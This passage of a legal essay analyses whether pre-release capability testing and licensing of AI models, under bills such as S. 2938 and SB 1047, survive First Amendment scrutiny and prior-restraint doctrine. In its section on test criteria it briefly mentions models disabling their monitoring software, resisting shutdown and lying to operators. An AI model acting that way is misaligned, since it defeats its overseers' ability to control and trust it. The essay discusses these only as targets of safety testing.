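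Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik raised a more radical objection in a 2023 white paper, one that would defeat listeners' claims entirely. They argued that AI outputs are not speech because a model has no ideas to express and only produces text that statistically resembles its training data. Salib agrees that outputs should not receive full protection, but he rejects this argument. He points out that models can solve problems that were not in their training data, and that a person can learn from a hypothesis or a political claim without knowing whether its source has a mind. His answer is persuasive, but the first federal judge to face the question was not ready to accept it.

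### The Garcia ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, its two founders and Google, claiming, among other things, that the chatbot was a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. They compared the chatbot to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

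In Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, the defendants relied mainly on their users' right to receive content, not on their own right to publish it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) calls this choice interesting. The defendants objected in particular to Garcia's request for a court order changing how the chatbots worked, which they said would violate their users' right, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Garcia's lawyers cited a precedent involving a talking cat to argue that there was no speech to protect without a person as the speaker. The company called that precedent "misplaced," according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*.

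On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. The Free Speech Center reported that she agreed the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son*). According to Barthold, she relied on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* and doubted that the chatbot's replies reflected any human expressive choice.

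This reasoning gives listeners a right to receive speech from a source with no rights, but it removes most of that protection by counting output as speech only if a human being chose to express something. Barrett had also only asked whether such a choice was necessary. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE made a similar complaint, calling the judge's reliance on the concurrence misplaced and urging her to let the company appeal immediately.

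The case had settled by March 2026, reportedly along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. The order is therefore one trial judge's provisional view and binds no other court. It also arose from a claim for damages after a child's death, which is very different from a rule that blocks a model before anyone has used it.

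Barthold names two other 2025 rulings that draw on Barrett's concurrence, both about social media feeds rather than chatbots. One came from a North Carolina state court. The other, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, matters more because it came from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California. The court left most of a California law on personalized feeds for minors in force, reasoning that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how its algorithm works. A developer suing in federal court there would probably need evidence about its training methods to prove that it shapes what its model produces.

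### Delaying a whole model

The plainest First Amendment violations in this debate are laws that forbid a particular message, such as criticism of the president. S. 2938 would instead block all of a model's output, whatever the subject, until the developer complied. That would suppress far more text than a ban on one topic, but it gives a judge less reason to suspect censorship. Sunstein lists a flat ban on certain kinds of AI, and a pause, among content-neutral restrictions. Courts often uphold such restrictions under intermediate scrutiny, especially if people still have other good ways to communicate.

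A developer would have trouble showing that delay silences it, because it could still publish its opinions under its own name and run its older models. In *Moody*, Florida and Texas wanted to change what the platforms conveyed, whereas S. 2938 would not change the answers a developer had trained its model to give. Salib imagines a law against releasing GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, if it produced the formula for a new chemical weapon. Such a law need not stop OpenAI itself from posting the formula, so he sees it as a restriction on the machine and not on the company's speech. The developer would have a much better claim if officials used the waiting period to demand different answers on political subjects, because the government would then be editing the model's output.

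A user's First Amendment claim depends largely on what other tools are available. If one company's model is a month late and its competitors' models are on sale, she can still write and publish what she wants. Her claim is stronger if the rule holds back every new model, or if testing takes a long time, which S. 2938 does nothing to prevent. She could also cite *Minneapolis Star Tribune v. Commissioner* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink. A law can therefore violate the First Amendment by burdening the tools of speech, even if it does not restrict any message. But that tax singled out the press, whereas the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 also covers systems that produce no language.

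A listener who wants to use an unreleased model has a different problem, because she cannot say what she is missing. The answers she wants do not exist yet and will depend on what she asks, whereas Corliss Lamont wanted a particular issue of the *Peking Review* that someone had already printed and mailed to him. She can fairly say that no other model will give exactly the same answers, but *Murthy* requires a specific connection to the speaker. If an emergency order takes away a model that a customer has been using, she can point to a much more definite loss. If other courts follow Conway on this point, the developer could raise the users' rights itself.

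A court may not have to choose among these theories. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that would shut down a platform with some 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Both the company and some of its users had sued. A developer and its users would be wise to both challenge a deployment condition, so that the government cannot end the case by showing that one of them is not a speaker.

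## Whether a pre-release test targets what a model says or what it does

If a court accepts that delaying a model's release restricts speech, such as a scientist's publication of weights or a user's access to answers, it must choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. That choice depends mostly on why the law restricts the speech. The government will say that its tests measure what a model can do, much as a crash test measures what a car does in a collision. Developers will answer that a language model produces only words and code, so a test of its abilities is a test of what it says.

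### Content-based laws and the O'Brien test

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on loudspeakers at night is content-neutral, but a ban on antiwar speeches through loudspeakers is content-based. Courts also treat a law that looks neutral as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Viewpoint-based laws, which favor one opinion over another, are the hardest to defend.

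Some laws regulate conduct that people occasionally use to make a point. David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under the test it announced, such a law is valid if it meets four conditions:

- The government has the constitutional power to enact it.
- It furthers an important interest.
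- That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
- The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

O'Brien lost because the government wanted men to keep their draft cards whatever they thought of the war. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), when a law mainly regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a standard close to rational-basis review.

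The third condition causes the most trouble for AI testing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on material support for terrorist groups regulated conduct. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court held that the ban, as applied to them, depended on the content of their teaching, so it reviewed the law more strictly than *O'Brien* would require. The government still won because the Court deferred to its judgment about national security. A rule against models that teach people to build weapons also seems to depend on the content of what is taught.

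### Three recent rulings

Congress passed the sale-or-shutdown law at issue in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) because it feared that China would collect data on the app's American users and secretly alter what they saw. The Supreme Court relied on the first concern, which applied regardless of what users posted, and observed that TikTok could not escape the law by changing its speech. The second concern is harder to call content-neutral, but the justices did not have to decide how to review a law with mixed motives because the record showed that Congress would have acted on data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral.

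The Court applied intermediate scrutiny leniently. TikTok argued that China had better ways to spy and was unlikely to demand its data, but the justices deferred to Congress's contrary prediction because it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court answered that a content-neutral law need not be the least restrictive option, provided it is not substantially broader than necessary.

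*Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. That criterion sounds content-based, but the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. Minors have no constitutional right to see such material, and the majority reasoned that adults have no right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on adults was incidental.

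The government could adapt this reasoning to AI by arguing that if nobody has a right to release a model that helps people make weapons, checking every model burdens the harmless ones only incidentally. The argument works only if the dangerous output is unprotected. The Court's list of unprotected speech includes obscenity, fraud, incitement and speech integral to crime, but not technical information that a criminal might use. One of the losing side's lawyers argues in a Cato Supreme Court Review article, also titled *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), that the ruling is limited to material harmful to minors. The lawyer has an obvious interest in reading the ruling narrowly, but the opinion does rest on the special rules for children.

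*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for the government to defend a law by classifying the speech it restricts as conduct. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to practice conversion therapy on minors, meaning any attempt to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued. Colorado described her work as treatment and argued that its law mostly regulated conduct. Eight justices rejected that argument, holding that courts must look at whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand.

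They allowed a law to restrict speech as a side effect of regulating conduct if the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or if the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. The Court's example of the second was a ban on outdoor fires that also stops someone from burning a flag.

After *Chiles*, the government cannot establish that a test targets what a model does just by calling it a "capability evaluation". But the case involved one person speaking to another, which the Court called perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech. The ruling does not help a developer whose weights or outputs are not speech.

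Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on content but not viewpoint would be a harder case, because the Court has often relaxed its review when there was no realistic danger that officials were suppressing ideas. This qualification could matter more for AI, since rules about instructions for making nerve gas could fit that description. But the majority opinion, which both justices joined, describes strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws.

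### Why a compute trigger is probably neutral

The compute threshold in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, does not depend on a model's answers, so a developer cannot avoid the duty to take part in testing by changing them, just as TikTok could not avoid the law that applied to it by changing its videos. Because the test results do not determine whether the developer may release the model, officials cannot use them to reward some answers over others.

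The threshold singles out the developers of the largest models. The Court allows such distinctions when a special characteristic of the regulated speaker justifies them, and heavy computation is a plausible, if rough, sign of unusual ability. Developers could object that smaller models may be dangerous too, but the Court rejected that kind of objection in *TikTok*, saying the government need not address every part of a problem at once.

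Even if the trigger for evaluation is neutral, a court would treat S. 2938 as content-based if its purpose were to control what models say. The bill aims to give Congress data about "adverse AI incidents." Most of these, such as loss of control or a threat to critical infrastructure, have little to do with disfavored opinions, so a court would probably treat the bill as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would face a heavier burden if the court considered the evaluation requirement a prior restraint.

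The analysis changes if a later law makes release depend on passing the test. A developer could then win approval by changing what its model says, and the government would have to defend each test criterion separately. The same problem could arise if Congress approved a new definition of a covered system that replaced the compute threshold with a list of abilities.

### The argument over SB 1047

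California's legislature debated a law of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. The June version would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Developers that could not certify this would have had to take precautions against misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill that September.

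In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein answer critics who said the bill violated the First Amendment. They argue that the bill would have restricted model weights because of the dangerous things the weights make possible, not because of anything they express. In their hypothetical, regulators require red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior. If the model designs a new biological weapon, the developer must add effective controls or shelve the model until safety methods improve. The three writers compare this requirement to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

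They accept that a law forbidding AI systems from criticizing the government would be invalid, and that regulators could not reject every safety certificate unread or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. They also argue that even if model outputs are speech, the most hazardous ones probably belong to categories that governments may restrict, such as speech integral to crime or speech that materially assists foreign terrorists.

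Some criticism of the bill was weak. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, cites *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* to support its claim that programming language is protected speech. Those cases concerned indecent material on the internet and violent video games, and neither decided when code is speech. In The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?*, computer scientist Jeremy Straub argues more broadly that the First Amendment forbids most restrictions based on content, and that limits on AI-generated material restrict content. But "content" in this doctrine means what speech communicates, and a rule can limit a machine's output for other reasons, such as the electricity it uses.

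Volokh made a much better objection on a panel with Rozenshtein, published as *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024). He said that concerns about the safety of language models are almost always about harm caused by the content of their output. If a model wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as safe to eat, the injury is physical, but it happens because someone believed the answer. Volokh asked the other panelists for an example of a safety audit aimed at any other kind of harm. Paul Ohm, the moderator, suggested one for addictive design, and Volokh replied that even addiction might result from the appeal of the content.

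Rozenshtein suggested treating a model as a tool for speech, as Salib does. Volokh answered that the government may restrict a bullhorn near a hospital because of the noise, but may not restrict typewriters because of the messages people type on them. He is right on this point, because calling a model a tool does not explain why the government wants to restrict it.

The comparison with fires has the same weakness. A firefighter can enforce a burn ban without knowing whom an effigy represents, but someone testing a model for weapons knowledge has to read the answer and judge whether the instructions would work. The Supreme Court explained in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about billboards, that a law is not content-based merely because officials must read speech to enforce it. But those officials read a sign only to learn whether it advertised something located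 elsewhere, while weapons testers evaluate the substance of what they read.

However, Volokh's objection does not cover every pre-release test. A model attacks a computer network by producing text, but that text consists of commands that another machine carries out. No person has to read them, believe them or decide to act on them. The Second Circuit distinguished a program from a recipe on this ground in *Corley*. Asking whether the harm depends on a person understanding the model's output is therefore a better legal test than asking whether the output consists of words.

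### Applying the distinction to test criteria

A test for autonomous cyberattack is the easiest to defend. Testers can connect a model to an isolated network and record whether it breaks into another machine, which doesn't require judging any idea. The test is harder to defend if it also covers explaining a software flaw to a person, since security researchers regularly publish such explanations.

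Tests for evading the developer's control can also be functional, such as when testers check whether a model disables its monitoring software or resists shutdown. But the definitions in S. 2938 are much broader. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any deviation from rules that designers or operators have set, so it could literally cover a customer-service model that criticizes its company after the company told it not to. Tests for deception are harder to classify, because testers must compare a model's statements with the truth. Still, testers do not have to take sides on any public question, and it is hard to see why a developer would claim a right to release a model that lies to its operators.

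A test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon usually targets what the model says. A model that writes out a method for growing a dangerous pathogen has produced something very like the recipe in *Corley*. The government could instead test whether a model can run laboratory equipment by itself, but that would miss the risk that a person follows the model's instructions. If outputs are speech, testing for help with weapons is therefore probably content-based, although it favors no viewpoint.

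S. 2938's phrase about "weaponization" by adversaries is less precise, and could refer to attacks on power stations or to a foreign government's use of a model to write propaganda. A test of how well a model persuades American voters would raise the concern that the Court avoided in *TikTok*. Gorsuch wrote there that people can describe the same conduct as either covert manipulation or editorial discretion.

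The bill's most troublesome criterion is a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Read literally, the "and" requires all three harms, though the drafters probably meant any of them. A tester could measure whether a model identifies people from surveillance footage, which is a fairly concrete threat to liberty. But a tester could also lower a model's score for defending gun control, or for opposing it, depending on which liberties the tester considered. If release depended on the score, developers would have a strong claim that officials were judging political ideas.

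Criteria based on competition and labor markets raise a different problem. Officials could estimate how many bookkeepers a model might replace without examining any opinions. But if they blocked a model because it wrote novels or news articles too well, they would be restricting speech to protect other speakers from competition. The Court rejected a similar aim in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), holding that the government may not limit some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others. These criteria are much less dangerous in S. 2938 than they would be in a licensing law, because the bill lets a developer release its model whatever the tests find.

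### Excluding publicly available information

SB 1047 partly addressed the charge that it suppressed knowledge. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from sources other than the covered models, such as a chemistry textbook.

The exclusion makes it easier to argue that a law targets the added danger from a model rather than a subject such as chemistry or biology. It also prevents the government from blocking a model for information that anyone can find in a library. But it does not make a weapons test content-neutral, since testers must still read the answer and compare it with other sources. The law would also still restrict new information, which is often the most valuable kind in science.

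The exclusion would not be simple to apply, because a model might collect 50 published facts, correct the errors and arrange them into a working plan that is not itself public. A drafter would do better to cover such plans explicitly and have the test measure whether people with the model accomplish substantially more than people using ordinary sources. S. 2938 has no such exclusion, but it has less need for one than a licensing law would.

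### A biological-weapons test under both standards

Suppose Congress enacts a licensing law that requires officials to refuse a model's release if testing shows it would substantially help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon capable of killing thousands. The law does not count help already available from public sources, and a developer can fix its model and apply again.

The government's interest in preventing mass murder would satisfy either standard. If a court accepted the argument in Lawfare, or extended Kagan's reasoning in *Chiles* to AI, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. Congress would then need substantial evidence that the danger was real, but not proof that anyone had already used a model for such an attack. *TikTok* suggests judges would give Congress's predictions considerable respect, particularly on national security.

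The evidence would still have to be more than speculation. In a letter opposing SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats objected that standards and evaluations for AI were significantly underdeveloped. Another letter from committee Democrats cited a 2024 report by a Commerce Department agency that advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them at that time. That advice concerned the models of 2024 and is weak evidence about much stronger ones. A licensing law has an advantage because the government can defend each refusal with test results for that model. The results would be persuasive only if the test had been shown to predict what people could do in a laboratory, and not just how well a model answers exam questions.

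Secrecy could weaken that advantage. S. 2938 calls for classified testing, and a licensing program would probably keep its biological tests classified too. In *TikTok*, the Court upheld the law on the public record without relying on the government's classified evidence, and Gorsuch warned against using evidence the other side could not see. Officials would need to disclose enough about a failed test for a judge to evaluate it and the developer to respond, without publishing the dangerous instructions.

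The law would fit its purpose reasonably well under intermediate scrutiny, because it would block only models that failed the test, and only until their developers fixed them. Developers could object that blocking a model would also withhold all the harmless poems and programs it might write. The government would answer that it cannot separate the dangerous ability from the rest of an open-weight model once people can download and alter it. A judge would probably accept that answer, even if a milder policy might have worked.

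Strict scrutiny would require much more. In *Paxton*, the Court identified *Humanitarian Law Project* as the only case in which a law had triggered and satisfied strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. In *Brown*, it refused to defer to California's view of disputed research on violent video games. The national-security subject would help the government, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*. The appeals court in the TikTok case also upheld the law at issue while assuming that strict scrutiny applied. But officials would still have to explain why each less restrictive option was inadequate.

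One option is to control the physical materials instead, as the first House Science Committee Democrats letter proposed. Congress could require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they request. The government could reply that such checks may miss an order split among several suppliers, and that much laboratory equipment has ordinary uses. It would need evidence for those claims, since an imperfect alternative might still work well enough when combined with others.

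The government could also allow hosted access with filters, monitoring and identity checks for people who need advanced biology. Salib and his coauthors noted in 2024 that no reliable method prevented users from getting around a model's safeguards. That helps to justify testing the safeguards, but it doesn't justify refusing a hosted service that passes. A developer cannot keep such safeguards in place once it releases the model's weights. A court applying strict scrutiny might therefore uphold a refusal to let a developer publish the weights, while requiring the government to allow the same model as a hosted service.

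## When the government may stop publication of dangerous information

If a court treats blocking a model's release as a prior restraint, the government could lose even after proving that the model helps people make weapons. To stop a publication in advance, officials have usually had to show that grave and immediate harm is nearly certain, a higher standard than strict scrutiny. The leading cases are Near v. Minnesota, about a Minneapolis scandal sheet; New York Times v. United States, about a secret history of the Vietnam War; and United States v. Progressive, about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

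### Near v. Minnesota

In the autumn of 1927, a weekly called The Saturday Press alleged that a gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in Minneapolis and that the police chief took part in graft. A Minnesota law let officials ask a judge to shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. A judge shut down the paper and barred the defendants from publishing anything similar under any name.

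The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*, relied on the English jurist William Blackstone, who defined freedom of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, but not from the consequences of printing something illegal. The officials could still sue for libel. The law spared publishers who proved that their charges were true and their motives good, but the Court thought this exception made the law no better, because a legislature that could demand such proof could make any publisher justify himself to a judge before printing.

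Courts prefer punishment after publication to an injunction beforehand, although a long prison sentence may deter a publisher just as effectively. Prosecutors must convince a jury that a publication broke the law, and by then the public has read it. An official seeking an injunction need only convince a judge, who has to predict the effect of words that few people have seen. Under *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), a person who disobeys an injunction usually cannot argue in defense that it was unconstitutional, but a person charged under a criminal statute can argue that the statute is.

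All of this assumes that punishment after publication is a workable alternative. It may not be for an open-weight model, since a fine cannot recall copies already downloaded. In *Near*, the Court allowed for such cases. It said that in wartime the government may stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. It also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence. The troopship remains the standard example because an enemy already waiting would learn when to attack, and the deaths could not be reversed.

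The Court did not explain which rules count as prior restraints. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a background page from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), notes that later cases did little to clarify this.

### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, copied a classified 7,000-page study of how the United States made its decisions about Vietnam. The New York Times began publishing material from it on June 13, 1971, and the Nixon administration went to court to stop the Times and then the Washington Post. Before the end of the month, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

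In an unsigned opinion of only a few paragraphs, the Court held that the government carries a heavy burden when it seeks a prior restraint and had not met it, but did not define that burden. All nine justices also wrote separately, so what the government must show has to be drawn from their individual opinions.

Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no such injunction. Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. He complained that the government had argued only that publication "could" or "might" do harm. He thought even the temporary orders in the case were unconstitutional. But he was willing to assume that the exception might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

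Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Mark and Scher mistakenly attribute these words to the Court as a whole, but lawyers do commonly treat them as the test. Three justices dissented, so the government would have won if it had persuaded Stewart and White.

Both men believed that some of the disclosures would be harmful. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he voted for the newspapers, partly because Congress had not authorized such injunctions. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied entirely on that lack of authorization. Congress had refused in 1917 and 1957 to pass laws that would have made the newspapers' conduct illegal, and he did not think a court should give the government a power that Congress had refused it.

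A deployment condition enacted by Congress would answer Marshall's objection and partly answer White's. Stewart wrote that courts would still have to decide whether such a law was constitutional. If the executive branch imposed the restraint without a statute, a developer could use Marshall's argument in full.

White also mentioned advance restrictions on speech that courts routinely accept, such as copyright injunctions and orders that forbid employers to threaten their workers. He distinguished them because they did not involve the government stopping the press from publishing information about the government's own affairs. Most model releases do not involve that either, so government lawyers might argue that a rule about releasing commercial software belongs with these accepted restrictions.

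### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, a judge concluded that the government had met Stewart's test. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

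It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some data on nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. The Act forbids anyone from disclosing this data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. A court may issue an injunction against a person who "is about to engage in" a violation, according to the text published by GovInfo.

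The definition does not depend on where the information came from. James Goodale's *'Born Classified'* (1979) explained that, on the government's theory, the definition covered even information that nobody had leaked and no official had classified. Under that theory, a writer who worked out the design of a bomb from library books could not lawfully publish it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 against publishing the article. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not publicly available and could help a medium-sized nation build the weapon faster. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, although the United States had first exploded one about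 26 years earlier.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and because no statute had authorized an injunction against publishing them. He also cited a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

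Warren said he was applying Stewart's test, but he loosened it considerably. Before the article could lead to an attack or a threat, a foreign government would have had to read it, decide to build a bomb and spend years building one. Warren avoided most of that uncertainty by treating the faster spread of the weapon as the damage. Brennan probably would not have agreed that this was comparable to endangering a ship already at sea.

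The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. The government had mistakenly put two classified reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, and it conceded that one of them revealed all three of the concepts it was trying to protect. Warren refused in June, holding that the library's mistake had not placed the reports in the public domain. He described newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculative. In its own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated one or more of the concepts.

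By then the case had attracted amateurs who were determined to show that the information was not secret. One of them, a programmer named Charles Hansen, described the design in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper, The Press Connection, printed it on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day, though it said it might bring criminal charges. On October 1 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without giving reasons, and the magazine published the article in November.

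No appellate court ever reviewed Warren's reasoning. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. As a trial judge's opinion, it can only persuade other courts, and the appeals court vacated the injunction. The government can cite the opinion to show that a federal judge once stopped the publication of weapons information. A publisher can reply that the article appeared eight months later and the predicted disaster did not follow, although that does not prove the risk was small.

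### Could a capability test prove enough?

Suppose officials test a model before release and find that it would help people carry out an attack that kills thousands. A court applying Stewart's words would have to decide whether releasing the model would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

Irreparable harm is the easiest part for the government to prove, because nobody can reverse mass deaths or recall published weights. For a hosted model, however, the government would have to show that the developer would probably discover the misuse too late to stop an attack.

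It is harder for the government to show that releasing a model would directly cause harm, because someone has to obtain the model, choose to commit murder, find the materials and avoid the police. The need for a second person's choice does not automatically defeat the government's case, since a troopship whose movements are published sinks only if an enemy chooses to fire. But in wartime the enemy's intentions are known. Officials who want to stop a model release would have a much stronger case if they had evidence that a particular group was trying to make a weapon and lacked only the knowledge the model would provide.

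An attacker could start using the model on the day of its release, but growing and spreading a pathogen might take months. Brennan's requirement that the event be immediate would probably exclude such a delayed attack. Stewart's version is more likely to cover it, especially if no one could intervene once the weights were public.

The government's greatest obstacle is the requirement of certainty. If a release added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives. Most regulators would consider that ample reason to act, and Warren's comparison of errors would support them. But the government would lose under Stewart's test, because there would be a 99.9 percent chance that the added damage never occurred.

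The government's best reply would be to define the damage as the spread of the capability itself, as Warren did. An open-weight release would make the capability immediately and permanently available to everyone. The government's case would be stronger in one respect than it was in 1979, because a small group might be able to make a biological weapon, while a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a state. But if making dangerous knowledge available counted as damage in itself, officials could suppress a good deal of chemistry and microbiology. A judge who accepted the argument would need to limit it to exceptional cases and would probably require very strong evidence.

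Good evidence would begin with a trial of what people can do with the model's help. For example, 200 volunteers without laboratory training could attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as growing a pathogen, with half using only ordinary sources and half also using the new model. If 4 succeed in the first group and 40 in the second, the model has made a large difference. For an open-weight release, testers should also remove the model's safeguards before the trial, as a determined user would.

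Even that result would only show that more people could make a weapon. The court would also need evidence of how many of them want to, whether they could buy the materials, and what else might stop them. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that the government had direct evidence of the hydrogen bomb's destructive power but that AI had produced no comparable demonstration. A good trial would supply some of the missing evidence, but it would prove only that more people have one of the necessary skills, whereas a bomb test proves that the weapon works.

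The judge would also need time to understand the evidence. In the Pentagon Papers case, Chief Justice Burger complained in dissent that the courts had moved so fast that no judge knew all the facts. In *The Progressive*'s case, Judge Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add to the opinions he already had. A capability trial has an advantage over competing affidavits because the developer's experts can examine the method and repeat the experiment.

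### When something similar is already available

An injunction does little good if people can get the same information elsewhere. Justice Douglas noted that many copies of the Pentagon Papers were in circulation and that nobody was controlling them. Justice White doubted that an order against two newspapers would prevent the damage. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* for much the same reason.

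A foreign developer may already have published the weights of a model that is nearly as capable, and no American court can recall those copies. The trial measuring how much the new model helps people would therefore have to let the comparison group use the best publicly available models. If the new model helped only slightly more than those did, the government could not easily claim that releasing it would cause the harm.

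Warren's 1979 reasoning applies only partly to AI models. He found that the article was more accurate and complete than the scattered sources, and a new model might be much more reliable than its rivals. But he also reasoned that readers cannot tell whether an unofficial report of a secret is correct. That matters less for models, since anyone who downloads one can test it.

Warren thought that a delay could be worthwhile even if other countries were bound to build the bomb eventually. Officials could likewise argue that a six-month delay would let hospitals stock vaccines or let companies tighten their checks on DNA orders. They would need to show that someone would use the time that way. They would also have to explain how long the restraint should last, because other models may match an exceptional one within months.

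A model's weights are in one way easier to keep secret than the workings of the hydrogen bomb were. Hansen could reconstruct those by reading and thinking, but nobody can work out billions of weights from a description. A rival would have to train a comparable model, which may take an enormous amount of computing. But a single leaked copy would defeat an order against publication just as completely.

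### Research and products

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint because many deployment conditions would never involve a judge ruling on one dangerous publication. A classic prior restraint forbids particular private speech, as the injunction against Morland's article did. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme that lets people publish once they have gone through a regular process.

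They consider classifying AI research a classic prior restraint. Officials could declare a training method secret and forbid its publication, even if a university or company had discovered it. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act, because it already covers private research. They expect courts to protect academic papers fully, though perhaps not commercial research. They conclude that the government would need hard evidence to satisfy Justice Stewart's test, and they find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even one that threatens human survival.

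They also see practical difficulties in keeping research secret. Labeling a paper secret doesn't by itself stop anyone from sharing it, so the government must enforce the label, and a public trial can reveal more of what the government wants to hide. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials as well as information. AI research needs far less equipment, so the government would have to rely more on secrecy, which would be harder to maintain.

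Mark and Scher think licensing models is easier to defend because officials would apply published standards to every model above some level. Officials would also be trying to prevent dangerous conduct by machines and their users, not the spread of an idea. If a court still considered the standards content-based, the government would face strict scrutiny. That is a lighter burden than Stewart's test, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* the government did not have to prove that the terrorist groups were about to attack the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a summary of the project, describes the analysis as a starting point.

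The conclusion is sound for most commercial models, but the two labels do little to support it. Licensing was the original form of prior restraint. Blackstone's England had once required printers to get permission from an official licenser, and in *Near* the Supreme Court traced freedom of the press to the struggle against that power. A licensing scheme for speech needs deadlines and access to a court, but these safeguards do not give the government a reason to refuse a license. Brennan made a similar point in the Pentagon Papers case. He considered *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-licensing case that Mark and Scher rely on, inapplicable because it concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect.

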